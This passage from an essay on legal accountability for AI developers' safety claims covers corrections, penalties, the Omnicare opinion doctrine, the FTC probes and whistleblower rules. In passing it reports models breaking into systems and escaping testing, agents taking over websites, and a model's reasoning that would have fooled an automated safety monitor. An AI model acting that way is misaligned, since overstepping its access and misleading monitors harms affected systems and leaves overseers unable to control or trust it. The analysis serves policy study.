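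This is a good correction because Anthropic identifies the claim it is withdrawing and explains why that claim was too strong. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, hired METR to investigate and widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. The wider search found no further incidents as serious as the four already known. This result calls for some caution because Claude did the second stage of the search, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning would have persuaded one of its new automated monitors that nothing real was at stake. However, the search did find all four known incidents again.

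The mistaken explanation went uncorrected for 41 days. Anthropic attributes the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, but it could have reported the break-ins just as quickly without stating a cause.

A correction can also undermine claims it doesn't mention. Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" that misalignment of this severity was present. Anyone who had signed a claim about Mythos 5's alignment based on that auditing would have to reopen the claim, even though every reported test result was accurate.

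The replacement claim may be uncertain too. In October, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published separate analyses of another Mythos 5 incident, which happened during the institute's testing. According to Brinsa, Anthropic found that newer models started the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubts that the newer models behaved better because they recognised a test. The institute thinks this is unclear, because the newer models mention far more often that they are being tested. A signatory who wants to claim that the newer models are safer should report both views.

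Other disclosures have been less forthcoming. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* carries a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters did. Anthropic was more open, but US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to the company that it had not released the logs he requested or fully answered most of his questions.

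### From honest error to deceit

Hale's claim turned out to lack support, but whether anyone deserves punishment depends on what people knew and what they did to find out.

| | What happened at Larch's developer | A fair response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Hale compared the filter settings, but a software fault displayed the wrong one | Correct the claim and fix the fault |
| Carelessness | She never compared the settings | Retraining, loss of the role or a modest fine |
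| Recklessness | A tester warned her that the settings might differ, and she signed without checking | Dismissal and a serious penalty |
| Deceit | She knew that they differed | The heaviest penalties, including for anyone who told her to sign |

A false statement looks the same to readers in all four cases. Investigators can tell the cases apart only from records made at the time, such as the list of what Hale checked and any warnings she received. Keeping a detailed record therefore benefits a signatory only if she was careful.

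An honest error becomes deceit if the chief executive learns about the wrong setting and leaves the claim online until the next product launch.

### The rules on false statements

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a signatory who sincerely believed a false claim could still violate the law if no reasonable person would have made the claim without checking.

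The FRONTIER Act bill has nearly the same exemption but a narrower ban. In its report on a new model, a developer may not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or give a false impression on a subject the report has to cover. A careless developer probably wouldn't violate the ban, because it doesn't know that its statement is false. A reckless developer might also avoid liability, unless a court decided that it had deliberately avoided finding out. The exemption adds little because a developer that knowingly misleads others is rarely acting in good faith.

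The bill is stricter about the report that very large developers send to the government after an outside assessment. It penalises any material misrepresentation or omission, whether or not the developer knew of it, and has no good-faith exemption. A careless claim could therefore carry more legal risk in that report than in a public statement.

| Rule | Maximum penalty for a false statement | Who can bring the case |
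|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation, for large developers | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act bill | $1 million per violation, with each day a violation continues counted separately | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
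| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to the Commission's requests | European Commission |

The state penalties are tiny for the largest companies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. A European fine of three per cent of revenue over four such quarters would be about $2 billion. The European fine also covers negligence, but only in a company's answers to regulators, not in everything a system card says.

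The daily penalty in the federal bill could encourage quick corrections. The bill leaves open whether a violation continues for as long as a knowingly false report stays online. If a court decided that it does, the penalty for four weeks would be up to $28 million.

If Congress passed the bill, its limits on state laws could also weaken California's rule. A ban that covers only knowingly false statements might then replace one that also covers careless ones.

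Many safety claims, perhaps including Larch's about ransomware, fall outside all of the American rules because they don't concern catastrophic risk.

### When a sincere opinion misleads

These rules are easiest to apply to statements of fact. "We judge the risk to be low" is an opinion, and it may seem that the sentence cannot be false if the company really holds that opinion.

The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. After the government sued the company over alleged kickbacks, investors argued that the statement had been false. They relied on section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the documents a company files when it sells shares to the public.

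The court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A statement of opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion, or if the statement contains a false fact. For example, "we believe Larch is safe because outside experts tested it" is false if no outside experts tested it.

But a sincere opinion can still mislead by omission. A reasonable investor who reads that a company believes its conduct is legal will assume the company has looked into the question. The statement may mislead if the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised the opposite. The company doesn't have to disclose every doubt, because reasonable investors know that opinions involve weighing conflicting evidence. For example, the court said a company could leave out one junior lawyer's disagreement when six more senior colleagues had approved.

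The same reasoning would help a reader test the sentence "we judge the risk to be low".

| Omitted fact | Would the opinion mislead? |
|---|---|
| Nobody tested the model for this risk | Yes, because readers would assume that someone had |
| The safety officer refused to sign | Probably, because her job was to make this judgement |
| An outside reviewer rated an unanswered objection as critical | Probably |
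| The company knew that the main test used the wrong filter | Yes |
| One engineer thought the test too small, and four specialists disagreed with him | Probably not |

Hedging can help if it is specific. Anthropic wrote that its assessment of Mythos 5.2 against the AI research threshold "is uncertain", which at least warns readers that the conclusion may be wrong. A general warning that all tests are imperfect would not excuse a company that knew its main test was broken.

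*Omnicare* is a securities law decision that protects people who buy shares. A court applying SB 53 might follow its reasoning, because SB 53 also forbids misleading statements, but would not have to. A hospital that bought Larch and suffered an attack would need a different legal claim.

The decision became more relevant to AI on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and warns that models could gain access to other companies' systems. A warning that something "could" happen can mislead if it has already happened. Almazora's *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026) reports that the filing also covers models that escaped testing. Mowshowitz still thinks the company greatly plays down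 the danger.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims without a law specific to AI, which may help buyers of AI products. Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that a claim or omission is deceptive if it matters to consumers and is likely to mislead those who act reasonably. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so Larch's developer could not defend "fewer than 1%" with a test it ran afterwards.

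Whether a statement counts as advertising depends on its context. Brinsa points out that telling a model in a prompt that it has no internet access is not advertising, but telling a business customer that agents run in isolated environments might be. A system card falls somewhere between the two, because it is a technical document that customers read before they buy. If the company quotes the card in sales material, it becomes much easier to treat as a product claim.

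The commission can also act against unfair practices, even if nobody made a false claim. It must then show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. General anxiety about advanced AI would not be enough.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that the commission would not say whether it had found any violation. Two weeks later, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that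 each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators could use these documents to compare what a company told customers with what its own records showed at the time.

On October 26, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives as part of an investigation, which is not in itself an accusation. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported on November 4 that the commission had not named the executives, set a public date or announced action against either company.

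If the commission finds deception, it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. The order could require a developer to have proof before making any new safety claim, which might change its conduct more than a fine would. States have their own consumer laws, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI under them.

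### Company, officer or verifier

All these rules are aimed mainly at the company. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill penalise developers for false statements, but not the officers who approve them. The FRONTIER Act bill would allow prison terms of up to ten years for individuals, but only for wilfully breaking an emergency order to restrict a model.

An executive is more exposed under other laws. The FTC can name someone who took part in a deceptive practice or had the power to control it. Section 11 goes further by letting investors sue all of the directors and everyone else who signed the filing for a share offering. The chief executive and most of the directors must sign it. An individual can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the filing, but the company doesn't have that defence.

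As a result, accountability differs between Anthropic's two statements about its AI research threshold. No named person signed the conclusion in the November 9 system card, which was about whether a model was dangerous. The people who signed the next day's prospectus could have to defend its conclusion in court if people buy shares relying on it. At present, the law makes it clearer who answers to investors for a safety judgement than who answers to everyone else.

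The licensed verifier would be the best protected. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, nobody could sue it for losses from a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except in cases of death or serious injury. A company that lost $2 billion could therefore recover nothing from the verifier, even if the verifier had lied. People who were seriously injured, or representatives of those injured or killed, could sue for wilful misconduct, but they would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

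Some protection is reasonable, because no verifier could pay for a disaster on that scale, and without immunity few competent organisations might take the work. But the bill protects a verifier that ignored obvious warnings almost as well as one that missed a subtle flaw. It also sets no fine for knowing misrepresentations by verifiers, although it forbids them. A better rule would cap a verifier's liability for carelessness but not for recklessness.

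The government would still have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to look hard for weaknesses, but also a reason to list every conceivable one, which could make the important ones harder to find. The bill grants immunity to the organisation but does not mention the partner who signs, so lawmakers should settle whether a victim could sue the partner instead.

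### Whether liability makes developers say less

Unfortunately, a company's lawyers could conclude from this that disclosing less is safer. Investigators can now read Anthropic's account of its own mistakes, and they would have learned much less from two bland paragraphs. Outside evaluators may worry too. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names METR in the inquiry, though Brinsa describes METR's part as a request for information. An evaluator that expects a regulator to read its notes may still write fewer of them.

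Evidence from financial markets supports the worry. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies told investors less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that technology companies published more forecasts after Congress gave honest forecasts greater legal protection. Neither study concerns safety, but a statement about what a model might do resembles a forecast.

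Requiring certain contents by law is the most direct remedy, because a company can't then avoid liability by leaving them out. This works only if the requirements are more specific than California's. A requirement to state the number of tests, the filter setting and any unresolved objections would give a lawyer worried about liability less room to leave out details.

Companies also publish useful material that no law requires, such as Anthropic's raw survey answers. SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements covers anything a company says about catastrophic risk, so each extra page adds some legal exposure. The federal ban covers only the subjects that a report must include, which better protects companies that publish voluntarily but leaves misleading blog posts to other laws. California's approach seems preferable as long as courts apply the good-faith exemption generously to people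 who checked their work.

Prompt corrections deserve similar protection. American courts generally don't let an injured person use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because owners might otherwise leave the danger in place. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to corrections published within a few days. Investigators could still use the original records, so a correction would not protect a company that had lied.

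None of this helps if the company hides the problem and outsiders don't know what to ask for. Employees often do know, but until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company and threatened to take away their vested shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after the terms became public.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem and normally inform directors every quarter.

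The FRONTIER Act bill has no whistleblower section. It would let any member of the public report a critical incident confidentially, but it would not stop a developer from dismissing an employee it identified as the source. California's protections might remain in force under the bill, since they concern employment rather than a developer's disclosures, but they also have gaps. For example, SB 53 would not protect the engineer who found the wrong filter setting if she worked for a contractor.
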